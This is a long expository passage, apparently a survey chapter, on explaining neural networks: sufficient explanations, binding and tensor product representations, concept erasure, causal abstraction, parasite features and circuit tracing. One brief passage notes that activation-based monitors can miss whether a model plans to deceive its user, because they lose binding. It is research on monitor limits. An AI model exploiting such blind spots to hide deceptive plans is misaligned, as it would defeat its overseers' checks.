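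The smallest sufficient explanation is relatively easy to find for a neural additive model, in which a separate small network processes each feature and the final score is the sum of their outputs. Suppose the score is 3, any score of 0 or more means approval, and the worst allowed changes to five features would lower it by 0.5, 0.8, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5. The first three can lower the score by at most 2.8, so the result is still approval even if all three change. Letting either of the other two change as well could reverse the decision, so the smallest sufficient explanation consists of those two features.

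The calculation uses verification queries, in which a solver checks whether any input in a given range can push the output past a limit. Earlier work showed that the number of queries for an additive network grows only in proportion to its size. A single query can still be slow, because verifying a neural network is a hard problem.

Ranking the features fails when they interact. If either of two features is enough for approval, changing one doesn't affect the decision, but changing both may reverse it. The worst-case effect of changing several features is then no longer the sum of their individual worst-case effects, and finding it requires examining combinations of features.

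In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove that even limited interactions make the problem as hard as it is for general networks. They consider scores of the form

F(x) = b + Σ f_T(x_T)

where b is a constant and each f_T is a small network that receives only the features in the set T. For some fixed limit on the size of these sets, finding the smallest sufficient explanation is Σ₂ᴾ-hard.

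Σ₂ᴾ is a class of problems about whether some choice works against every possible reply, like whether a game has a first move that wins whatever the opponent does. Here, the choice is a small set of features to hold fixed, and the reply is any combination of values for the others. Checking even one proposed explanation means showing that no reply defeats it, whereas a proposed solution to a large Sudoku is quick to check. Under standard assumptions, the number of verification queries must grow exponentially in the worst case.

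The proof turns logical formulas into networks. The formulas join several short conjunctions with "or", such as "(A and B) or (B and not C) or (A and B and C)". Each conjunction gets its own small network, which outputs 1 if the conjunction is true and 0 otherwise. The score is the sum of these outputs minus 0.5, so it is positive exactly when the formula is true. Finding a smallest sufficient explanation then means finding the fewest facts that guarantee the formula, which is known to be Σ₂ᴾ-hard. The theorem doesn't specify the limit on the size of the sets, so it leaves open whether interactions between pairs are enough to make the problem this hard.

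Refaeli and colleagues also identify two cases that remain manageable. In one, features interact only within small groups. If 12 features form three groups of four, each group has only 16 combinations of fixed and free features, compared with 4,096 for all 12 together. Because the worst effects of different groups add up, the method finds a smallest sufficient explanation with a number of queries proportional to the network's size, provided that the groups stay below a fixed size.

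The other case uses a stricter definition of "sufficient". Suppose one small network receives features 1 and 2, another receives features 2 and 3, and only feature 2 is free to change. Their outputs are −2 and 3 when feature 2 is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1. The sum is always 1, so features 1 and 3 are a sufficient explanation. Under the stricter definition, each network can use its own value for feature 2, even though no real input could have both. The lowest possible sum is then −4, so the explanation fails. The stricter definition lets the solver handle each network independently. Any explanation that passes is still guaranteed to be sufficient, but a smaller one may exist.

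They tested both methods on nine datasets, using networks with interactions between pairs of features. The comparison methods started with all features and removed them one at a time as long as the guarantee held. With separate groups, the new method produced the shortest explanations on all nine datasets. On German credit data, its explanations averaged 31% of the features, compared with 55% and 66% for the two comparison methods. The stricter definition gave the shortest explanations on only four, but it was usually much faster.

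Including interactions among more features improved accuracy but made the computation harder. On bicycle rental data, accuracy was 91.6% with pairs, 91.8% with sets of up to three features and 93.0% with up to four. The method solved every case for pairs and triples, but finishing was much harder with sets of four.

These guarantees apply only to networks built as sums of small parts. For an ordinary network, Refaeli and colleagues suggest detecting its main interactions, training a new additive network that contains only those, and explaining the new network. In their experiments, the new network was about as accurate as the original. The guarantee would still cover only the new network, and the original could make a different decision about the loan applicant whose case is being explained.

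## Representing which property belongs to which object

Interaction formulas and most extracted rules start from a list of the concepts present in an input. If one picture shows a red square and a blue circle, and another shows a blue square and a red circle, the list for both is "red, blue, square, circle." A network that correctly answers "Is the square red?" gives different outputs for the two pictures. No formula over those four concepts can reproduce this, because its inputs are the same in both cases.

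Keeping track of which properties go together is called binding. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) use the same pair of scenes to explain why a network needs binding.

### Symbols that take an object

As long as x stands for a whole picture, Red(x) only means that there is red somewhere in it. To separate the two scenes, a predicate has to take an object as its argument. If a and b are the objects in each picture, the descriptions become

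first scene: Red(a) and Square(a) and Blue(b) and Circle(b)

second scene: Blue(a) and Square(a) and Red(b) and Circle(b)

The two lines differ only in their letters, which make "there is an x such that Red(x) and Square(x)" true of the first scene only. Relations need two arguments in a fixed order, since Chases(cat, dog) and Chases(dog, cat) describe different events.

This makes grounding harder. A probe that detects red anywhere in the picture is not enough, because the explainer also has to find out how the network marks the red as belonging to object a. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) measures this extra information as I(O; Z | F), the information that a representation Z contains about the objects O beyond what the features F already explain. If the two scenes are equally likely, someone who knows the four features still needs one bit of information to tell which scene it is,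 and a representation that only lists features doesn't provide it.

One way to represent which property belongs to which object is to use a separate symbol for every combination, such as "red square". Ten colours and ten shapes then need 100 symbols instead of 20, and adding ten sizes brings the total to 1,000 instead of 30. The symbols would also be unrelated, so the pattern for "red square" would not indicate that it shares a colour with "red circle". Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to this kind of label, which has no real parts.

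### Multiplying colours by shapes

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, offered a different solution, in work that began as a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn. A tensor product representation describes a structure as a set of roles, or slots, each with a filler. In the two scenes, the roles can be "colour of the square" and "colour of the circle", and the fillers are red and blue. Each role and each filler has its own vector. For example:

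- roles: square = (1, 1), circle = (1, −1)
- fillers: red = (3, 1), blue = (1, 2)

Adding all four vectors gives (6, 3) for both scenes, so addition alone loses the binding. Smolensky's method first takes the outer product of each filler and its role, then adds the products. The outer product multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role, so red in the role of the square's colour becomes (3×1, 3×1, 1×1, 1×1), or (3, 3, 1, 1).

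| Scene | Square's colour | Circle's colour | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | (3, 3, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 2, −2) | (4, 2, 3, −1) |
| Blue square, red circle | (1, 1, 2, 2) | (3, −3, 1, −1) | (4, −2, 3, 1) |

The first and third numbers are 4 and 3 in both scenes, which is red plus blue. The other two numbers represent the binding, and their signs flip when the colours swap.

We can recover the square's colour by taking the dot product of each pair of numbers with the square's role vector and dividing by 2, the vector's squared length. For the first scene, this gives (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, the numbers for red. For the second, it gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the numbers for blue.

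The reading is exact because the two role vectors are at right angles. If they had length 1 and a cosine of 0.6, the same procedure would return red plus 0.6 times blue. Smolensky called this unwanted contribution from the other filler "intrusion". It can be cancelled exactly as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, which limits the number of roles to the number of entries in each vector. Beyond that limit, errors build up gradually. By Smolensky's formula, random role vectors with 100 entries have an average intrusion of about 8%, and at around 13 bindings the total intrusion is as strong as the correct filler.

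With the roles "colour" and "shape", both scenes would contain red and blue as colours and square and circle as shapes, so their sums would again be identical. "Colour of the square" works here but fails for a picture with two squares. The roles therefore have to pick out individual objects, for instance by location. Assouel and colleagues found that models trained on images and text do something like this, using spatial indices that don't depend on what the object is, and they traced binding errors to failures of these indices. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) links errors in one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to overlap between the patterns of objects that share a feature. When the model looked for a target, its misplaced attention went mainly to objects with the target's colour or shape, much as we would expect from intrusion.

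### The Othello board

Smolensky designed his representation by hand. A board game is convenient for testing whether trained networks learn anything similar, because the roles and fillers are known. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer network trained on 20 million games of Othello, written as lists of moves. It predicts the legal next moves almost perfectly, although its training data did not describe the board. Earlier researchers found that linear probes can decode the board state from its activations if each square is labelled "current player's piece", "opponent's piece" or "empty".

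*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) starts from those probes. They have one direction for each of the three states of each of the 64 squares, which makes 192 directions with 512 weights each. Nothing in this collection connects the direction for "D4 is empty" with the direction for "D5 is empty" or "D4 is the opponent's".

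Their tensor product probe treats squares as roles and states as fillers. It learns one vector r for each square, one vector f for each state, and a linear map that turns the activation vector into a binding matrix B. The score for a square s being in state c is

score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c

Only B changes from one position to the next. Square vectors with 52 numbers and state vectors with two numbers were enough for 99% accuracy. Another version splits each square into a row and a column. Lee and colleagues also compressed the 192 original directions into fewer shared ones, ignoring squares and states, to test whether any compression would work as well.

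| Probe | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 192 separate directions | 98,304 | 99% |
| Squares × states | 56,582 | 99% |
| Rows × columns × states | 65,670 | nearly perfect |
| Separate directions, compressed to 80 | about the same as squares × states | 85% |
| Separate directions, compressed to 120 | about 1.5 times as many | 99% |

The saving is less impressive than it looks. Choosing among three states takes only two directions per square, because the probabilities depend on the differences between scores. The original 192 directions could therefore be replaced by 128, with 65,536 weights, which accounts for almost four fifths of the reduction to 56,582. The comparison with compression also slightly favours the tensor product probe, which learned its weights under the size limit, whereas the other directions were cut down after training.

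A probe's high accuracy isn't evidence of shared structure either. As a control, Lee and colleagues replaced OthelloGPT's activations with artificial ones, in which each combination of square and state had its own random vector. These vectors had no shared structure, but a tensor product probe still decoded them with 99% accuracy.

The geometry of the square vectors is better evidence. For the probe trained on OthelloGPT, about 60% of the vectors closest to a square's vector belong to its neighbours on the board, far more than in the control. The row and column distances between two squares explain 54% of the variation in their vectors' similarity, compared with 24% for the random code and 3% for a probe trained on boards with randomly chosen states. Some of the board's layout therefore comes from the statistics of the game and the form of the probe, but OthelloGPT's activations seem to add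 a good deal.

Lee and colleagues also edited the network's representation of the board. To change the state of a square, they replaced one product in B, translated the difference back into activations and added it at every layer. In 1,000 test positions, the predicted moves then matched the legal moves on the altered board with almost no errors, even when they made several changes at once. They tried a range of edit strengths for each position, so a single fixed strength might do worse. Editing with the separate directions worked about equally well, so the experiment confirms that the network uses the board information but doesn't show which of the two descriptions of it is correct.

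Multiplying out the tensor product probe's square vector, state vector and linear map gives an ordinary direction in activation space, and these directions closely match those of independently trained linear probes. With 64 numbers per square vector, the tensor product probe is another way of writing the linear probes. The activations also seem to contain no second copy of the board. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), removing a square's directions from the activations reduced a retrained probe's accuracy from 99.4% to 33%, the same as guessing.

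Lee and colleagues conclude that a bag of directions may be a projection of something more structured. They explicitly don't claim that OthelloGPT computes tensor products or keeps squares and states in separate parts of its activations. They also note that their probe requires the researcher to know in advance which structure to look for.

### From 192 pairs to a language

Othello is an easy case for binding. The squares never change, each has exactly one state, and nearly all of the 192 combinations of square and state occur often in training, so a network could use a separate direction for each. A language model doing the same for 50,000 words and ten grammatical roles would need 500,000 directions, most of them for rare combinations.

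In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct continuation is "tall". A network can solve this by giving each name and its attribute a shared identifier that doesn't depend on the words. Li and Webb swapped the identifiers inside the network and counted how often the answer switched. It switched 23% of the time with a five-word vocabulary and nearly always with larger ones. A network without the attention mechanism of language models behaved the same way. If variety in the data produces reusable binding, a game with three states may understate how much of it language models have.

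The most direct evidence comes from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, by McCoy, Soulos, Smolensky and colleagues (2026). They fitted tensor product formulas to the activations of seven language models. At every layer of one model, GPT-OSS-20b, they replaced the activations for the variable parts of the input with the formula's output. The model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar.

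They then tested whether the models store each pair separately, which Lee and colleagues' probe does not settle. They withheld some combinations when fitting the formula, such as the letter C in third position, and evaluated it on inputs that contained them. If every pair had an unrelated direction, the formula could place the withheld items only by chance, and with three of them it would be right one time in six. It did clearly better than that for almost every model and task, though GPT-OSS on arithmetic was an exception.

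McCoy and colleagues also edited GPT-OSS's representation of "The economists stopped the polite tourists". When they changed the role of "polite" so that it described the economists, the model responded as if the sentence were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. The researchers interpret the failures as a sign that language models only approximate a symbol system, as Smolensky argued in 1988. They also had to supply the roles themselves, and the best roles were specific to each task.

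*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) extends the link between factors and directions to sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". Zhang and McCoy calculated probes for the subject, verb and object from a fitted tensor product formula, and these performed about as well as probes trained in the usual way. But the formula explained only somewhat over 60% of the variation in the language models' activations.

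Language models don't rely on a single kind of role, either. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave models lists of who loves what, then copied the activations at the end of one prompt into another:

| | List | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from | Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea | What does Ann love? | pie |
| Copied into | Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea | What does Tim love? | tea |

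The new answer should be "jam" if the copied activations mean "the second pair", "ale" if they mean "the pair with Ann", and "pie" if they point directly to the word "pie". All three mechanisms occurred in the nine models tested. In longer lists of 20 three-item groups, position determined the answer at the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. A formula combining all three mechanisms reached 95% agreement with the models' predictions. A translation that gave each group a numbered slot would therefore work for short lists but fail in the middle of long ones.

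Some methods of reading a model lose the binding even when the model represents it. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) examined a small part of a language model's activations that other researchers had proposed monitoring because it translates readily into words. They used sentences such as "the doctor treats the nurse" and "the nurse treats the doctor". Probes on the full activations identified who did what with 97.5% to 98.9% accuracy in three models. Probes on the part that translates into words were 57% to 59% accurate, slightly worse than probes on a random part of the same size.

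However, the accurate probes failed on new pairs of people. After training on two pairs, such as doctor and nurse, they were right only 28% of the time on a third. This looks like evidence against reusable roles, but a tensor product representation would also make transfer difficult. Exchanging the doctor and the nurse changes the sum by

(doctor − nurse) ⊗ (agent − patient)

where ⊗ is the outer product, the agent is whoever acts and the patient is whoever is acted on. The change depends on the people as well as the roles, so a direction learned from doctors and nurses needn't work for drivers and passengers. That would explain accuracy near 50%, though not 28%, which Dawlah and colleagues attribute to the set-up of the probe.

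The loss of binding could matter a great deal for a monitor. In an example from Dawlah and colleagues, a list of words read from a model's activations could be the same whether the model plans to deceive its user or the user plans to deceive the model.

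## Testing a translation by intervening on the network

Two accounts of a network can predict the same outputs but describe different internal processes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example based on a puzzle from animal psychology. An animal sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether both pairs show the same relation. A pair of diamonds and a pair of smiling faces match because the objects within each pair are the same. Two pairs also match if the objects within each pair are different, but a pair of diamonds and a pair of different faces don't match.

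If each object is coded as 0 or 1, a network could solve the puzzle in at least two ways:

- Two-step account: B₁ records whether the first pair is the same, B₂ records whether the second pair is the same, and the answer is "yes" if B₁ equals B₂.
- One-step account: D₁ records whether the first pair is the same, D₂ works out the answer from all four objects at once, and the output copies D₂.

Both accounts give the right answer for all 16 possible inputs, so both have 100% fidelity to any network that solves the puzzle. But if someone reversed the network's record of the first pair, the answer would flip under the two-step account and stay the same under the one-step account, where nothing uses D₁. An intervention, meaning a deliberate change to an internal state, can therefore distinguish accounts that no test of outputs can. The zebra rule also needs this kind of test, because its high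 score does not establish whether the network uses stripes at all.

### Erasing a concept

The simplest intervention is to remove a concept. Concept erasure edits an activation vector so that the concept can no longer be detected in it, then runs the later layers on the edited vector. If the output changes, the network was relying on something the edit removed.

If removing a concept changes the network's label, that concept may not be the cause, because concept vectors overlap. Suppose "horse-like" is the direction (1, 0), "striped" is (0.6, 0.8), and a zebra picture produces the activation vector (1, 0.5), which scores 1 on both. Subtracting the part that points along "striped" leaves (0.4, −0.3). This lowers the "striped" score to 0, but it also lowers the "horse-like" score to 0.4, so a change in the label could come from either loss. Changing the activation vector to (1, −0.75) instead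 lowers the "striped" score to 0 and keeps the "horse-like" score at 1. However, this edit has length 1.25 instead of 1, so it may take the vector further from anything the network normally processes.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods for erasing a concept. The paper's own method, Ortho, makes the second kind of edit. SPLiCE rewrites the activation vector as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors and leaves out the vector for the erased concept. LEACE uses labelled examples to find the smallest change that stops every linear classifier from detecting the concept, although a classifier with a curved boundary might still detect it.

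### Which concepts are enough, and which are needed

Erasing concepts one at a time can miss their joint effects. The table shows what happens to a picture that contains concepts A and B under two possible rules.

| Rule for the label | Erase A | Erase B | Erase both | Smallest sets whose erasure changes the label | Smallest sets that are enough to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | changes | changes | changes | {A}, {B} | {A, B} |
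| A or B | no change | no change | changes | {A, B} | {A}, {B} |

Under "or", someone who erased only one concept at a time would conclude that neither concept matters. The sets in the last two columns distinguish the two rules, which Shapley values could not do.

Canizales and colleagues search for both kinds of set. A contrastive explanation is a set of concepts whose erasure changes the label, and no smaller set within it does the same. An abductive explanation is a sufficient explanation, as in the loan example, made of concepts. Keeping those concepts preserves the label no matter which others are erased, and no smaller set within it guarantees this.

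Checking an abductive explanation for 300 concepts directly could take nearly 2³⁰⁰ runs of the network. The researchers reduce this to one run, with every concept outside the explanation erased, by assuming monotonicity, which means that restoring an erased concept never changes the original label to a different one. Exclusive-or violates this assumption. Suppose a network outputs "other" when a picture contains both of two concepts or neither, and a different label when it contains only one. If a picture contains both, erasing them leaves the label at "other", so by the one-run test neither concept is needed, even though restoring just one would change the label. The researchers' experiments support monotonicity in the networks they study, but anyone who suspects an exclusive-or should test more combinations.

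The networks, CLIP, ResNet18 and VGG19, classified everyday pictures of animals and objects from the RIVAL-10 dataset and satellite pictures from EuroSAT. The researchers got each concept vector without labelled pictures by feeding captions that mention the concept into CLIP's text encoder and averaging the results. Linear maps carried the other networks' activations into CLIP's space and back. Each vocabulary had 150 to 300 concepts.

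"Harbour" alone was enough to keep the label for some correctly labelled ships, as was "forest" for some deer, which suggests that the networks rely on backgrounds. One contrastive explanation for ships combined "bay" with "countryside", where the activation vector pointed towards "bay" and away from "countryside". Since the set is minimal, erasing either concept alone left the label at "ship", so only a search over pairs could find this explanation.

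A single picture can have many explanations. For cars that ResNet18 labelled correctly, one search procedure found an average of 1,602 contrastive explanations per picture with the erasure method Ortho, 167 with LEACE and 56 with SPLiCE. But many pictures share explanations. For each of the four groups of pictures in the main results, at least one erasure method gave a set of five or fewer explanations that covered every picture in the group.

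The differences between methods partly reflect how many combinations each could test in the time available, but they also show that an explanation depends on how the concept was removed. SPLiCE often changed VGG19's label even when it erased nothing, because its rewritten vector was too inaccurate. The concept vectors may also be wrong. The set "smoke", "rat" and "duck" was among the most common explanations for why CLIP mistook lakes for forests. Erasure alone can't determine whether CLIP responds to something odd in these pictures or the vector named "rat" doesn't represent rats.

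### Swapping part of one run into another

Erasing a concept can show that it matters, but not that it plays the role a symbolic account assigns to it. An interchange intervention tests that role more directly by replacing part of the network's internal state with the value that part takes for another real input.

The theory behind this test is causal abstraction. A symbolic account is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables can be matched to parts of the network so that changing a variable always has the same effect as changing the matching part. The match must also hold in ordinary runs, when nothing is changed.

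A small network adapted from one that Geiger and colleagues built by hand shows how the test works. It receives four objects, x₁ to x₄, each coded 0 or 1, and has four hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

If the first two objects are the same, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If they differ, one of the two is 1. The other two units do the same for the second pair. Later layers then compute

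s = |(h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄)| − 0.99 × (h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄)

and the network answers "yes" if s is 0 or less. To test whether h₁ and h₂ hold the variable B₁ of the two-step account, a researcher would do the following:

1. Run a base input, such as 1, 1, 0, 1. The hidden units are 0, 0, 0, 1, so s = 0.01 and the answer is "no".
2. Run a source input, such as 1, 0, 1, 1. The hidden units are 1, 0, 0, 0, and the answer is again "no".
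3. Run the base input again, but copy h₁ and h₂ from the source. The hidden units are now 1, 0, 0, 1, so s = −1.98 and the answer is "yes".
4. Make the same change in the symbolic account. B₁ now has the source's value, "different", and B₂ keeps the base's value, also "different". The account predicts "yes".

The network's answer matches the prediction. Neither input alone can explain it, since each produced "no". If h₁ and h₂ had been the unused D₁ of the one-step account, the answer would have stayed "no".

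Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the account's prediction. Here it is 100% over all 256 pairs. The baseline for comparison is 50%, which the two-step account would score even if the network actually worked as the one-step account describes. In that network, swapping D₁ would never change the answer, while the two-step account predicts a change for half the pairs.

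### Searching for the variable

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. When Geiger and other researchers trained a network on a harder version of the equality puzzle, they could not match the two-step account to separate groups of units, but they could match it after rotating the activation space.

An alignment map re-expresses an activation vector in new coordinates, some of which stand for a variable of the symbolic account. It must be reversible, so that the researcher can edit the coordinates and turn them back into activations. For a layer of two units, a simple map takes their sum and their difference, which amounts to a 45-degree rotation apart from scale and sign. Suppose the base activations are (3, 1) and the source activations are (1, 5):

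| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Source | 1 | 5 | 6 | −4 |
| Base with the source's sum | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

If the sum holds the variable, this swap changes the variable and nothing else, although it changes both units.

Distributed alignment search learns a suitable rotation. It tries swaps, compares the network's outputs with the account's predictions, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the errors, while the network's weights stay fixed. Researchers then measure interchange-intervention accuracy on pairs not used in training. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies the method to a Llama language model and concludes that the model handles cyclic concepts through ordinary base-10 addition.

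Searching for the coordinates is more demanding than training a probe, because they have to change the output in the right way as well as carry information. But the map is trained to produce the predicted outputs, so a flexible enough map might produce them by itself.

### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed how serious this problem is. They allowed the alignment map to be any reversible function, and proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task. The proof considers only swaps between real inputs, as experiments do, and it makes five assumptions:

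- The possible inputs can be listed one by one. This is true of texts and digital pictures.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so the network never loses information about its input. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for language models with random weights, if one ignores rounding.
- From every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
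- The network is big enough to give each variable its own coordinate, in the right order, with a spare coordinate in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs the map in two parts. Since every input has its own activation vector, and there are more than enough numbers to go around, the map can give each vector a new code in which every coordinate identifies the whole input. Every coordinate, including the one called B₁, then determines whether the two items in the first pair are the same.

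The second part deals with swaps. In the equality puzzle, combining one coordinate from the source with the rest from the base gives 256 combinations. Only the 16 in which base and source are identical occur in ordinary runs, so the map can turn each of the other 240 back into any unused activation vector. It is defined to use a vector that makes the network give the answer the two-step account predicts. Suitable vectors are always available, because small changes to a vector that clearly produces "yes" still produce "yes".

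This construction gives perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, but the map, rather than the network, implements the algorithm. The same construction would also give perfect accuracy for the one-step account, or for a much stranger one.

A proof that a map exists doesn't mean that training can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained small networks with three layers of 16 units on an equality puzzle whose objects were lists of four numbers. With rotations, accuracy for the two-step account fell sharply in the third layer, as earlier work had found. With non-linear maps, made from reversible neural networks, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. Even when the network had random weights and had not been trained on the puzzle, the most complex map exceeded 80% accuracy.

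One algorithm, which copies the first object into a variable and works out everything else at the end, stayed at around 50% accuracy with every kind of map. A non-linear map could reach over 99% on 1,000 training examples, but less than 55% when it had to fit 1.28 million. The lookup table that the proof requires was apparently too large for the map.

The language experiments used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to. The right continuation is "Juana". The symbolic account has one internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The answer is the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA.

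Only the two larger models learned the task. But non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy even in models of every size with random weights, none of which could do the task. The theorem does not cover this result, because these models violate its last assumption. Since they don't choose the right name, the account can't describe how they do so.

### Would the map work on new names?

In these experiments, the test sentences were new to the map, but the names in them had appeared in its training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map no longer worked on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained version it still worked perfectly, and a rotation did reasonably well. The map for the random model had presumably learned to handle particular names, while the trained model treated new names the same way as old ones. This is the most useful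 practical reply to the theorem, because the test distinguished a real match from an invented one.

Geiger and colleagues reach a similar position by comparing the theorem to older philosophical arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical system implements any computation if any mapping is allowed. They accept much of that conclusion. Under an unrestricted map, even the one-step circuit implements the two-step account. Let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be true whenever D₁ equals D₂. B₂ then correctly records whether the second pair is the same. But changing B₁ while holding B₂ fixed requires changing D₂, which determines the output, so an unused record appears to control the answer.

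Geiger and colleagues still count this as implementation in a minimal sense, since a researcher can use it to control the circuit. But it lacks explanatory value, because people want an explanation to predict what a system will do with untried inputs. A child who solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by the two-step method, and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, should also solve it with arrows. A map that has to be rebuilt for arrows gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle variations of a task.

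They add that Sutter and colleagues found the required maps very hard to learn. That holds for the algorithm that copies the first object, but training found nearly perfect maps for the two-step account and the task with names. The argument against invented structure therefore has to rest on results from new inputs, not on how hard the maps are to learn.

Another reply is to restrict the map. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, consider networks in which each concept occupies its own block of coordinates. They prove that a change of coordinates is guaranteed to preserve every such match between blocks and concepts only if it never mixes blocks. It may rearrange coordinates within a block, or move them elsewhere if the block's label moves with them. Their example of a forbidden change replaces one of two variables with the exclusive-or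 of both. Setting the original variable to 0 then means making the new variable equal to the other one, rather than giving it a fixed value. The trick with D₁ and D₂ is nearly identical. But the theorem assumes that the blocks already match the concepts, and does not show how to find such a match.

### Too weak or too strong

Researchers usually allow only linear maps, based on the linear representation hypothesis. A linear map will miss any variable that a network stores non-linearly. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence can use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's size to store the symbol's position. Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a large pretrained language model stores a causal variable non-linearly, though researchers who search mainly with linear tools would be unlikely to find one.

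Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. A weak map may miss structure in the network, and a strong one can add its own. In the third layer of their equality network, for example, rotations did badly and non-linear maps did well. The layer may still hold the two comparisons in a tangled form that only a non-linear map can separate, or the network may have already merged them into its answer, so that the map recomputes them from what is left of the input. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these two cases.

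Researchers had a similar argument about probes, since a powerful probe can learn a concept that the network never computes. They proposed controls for memorisation and ways to trade accuracy against complexity, but never agreed on a standard. The Pythia results suggest that the map's complexity is worth reporting. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, simpler and simpler maps reached perfect accuracy, and the accuracy of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's own. Sutter and colleagues think this suggests linear coding but say they can't justify the intuition formally.

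Linear maps can miss structure, and *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that they can also indicate structure that doesn't exist. Its thought experiment adds one unit to a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are". The unit records whether the subject of the sentence is male or female, and no other part of the model uses it. Yet an alignment map can make gender appear to control the verb.

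The sum and difference from the earlier example are enough to do it. Let g be the extra unit, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". Let n be the direction that controls the verb, with "are" above zero and "is" below. Both nouns are singular, so n is −0.5 for each:

| Base | Source | Sum, from source | Difference g − n, from base | New n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | woman | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | are |
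| woman | man | −1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | is |

Both results fit the absurd rule that men take "is" and women take "are". The swap moves gender information from a unit that has no effect on the output into a direction that affects it. The 2026 paper calls the result a parasite feature, which combines one direction that separates the inputs with another that steers the output, although the two are not connected in the model's normal operation.

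A fidelity check would catch this rule, since the unedited model writes "is" after "the woman next to the counter". But it can't detect a false account that gives the right outputs, as with the two accounts of the equality puzzle. The researchers also found parasite features in real models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and adding two-digit numbers, using distributed alignment search with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

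In the toy example, changing n alone affects the verb but changing g alone never does, so the apparent effect of gender comes entirely from the map. The same check on a real network would require splitting the direction that the search found into the part that carries the information and the part that changes the output, and a layer with thousands of units allows many such splits.

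## Feature graphs and sentence descriptions of language models

Interventions test an existing account of a network, but researchers often have no account of a large language model and must first produce one for the answer they want to explain. Some draw a graph of named features. Naming the features is the grounding stage, and the arrows between them show their logical combination. Others train a second language model to describe an activation vector in English. This description covers both stages at once, because its words name concepts and its grammar combines them.

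### A replacement model

A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process the information at each token. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLP layers of two Anthropic models with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder uses a few features to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation vector. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

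The smaller model had 18 layers, and its largest transcoder contained 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token. In March 2025, the replacement model built from it chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest ones.

To explain a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and freeze the attention patterns at their original values. The replacement's output then matches the original model's exactly. The construction guarantees this match, as it did with the interaction formulas, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

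Each arrow in the graph has a strength:

strength of the arrow from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The arrows into a feature add up to its input, and the feature becomes active if this sum exceeds a threshold. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%. People then name the remaining features, mainly by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones into "supernodes".

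The grouping affects what the symbols mean. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active for all twelve. A symbol such as "say 'during'" therefore stands for a group of features that a person chose. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping by clustering features according to what influences them and what they influence. A language model then writes the descriptions.

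### From Dallas to Austin

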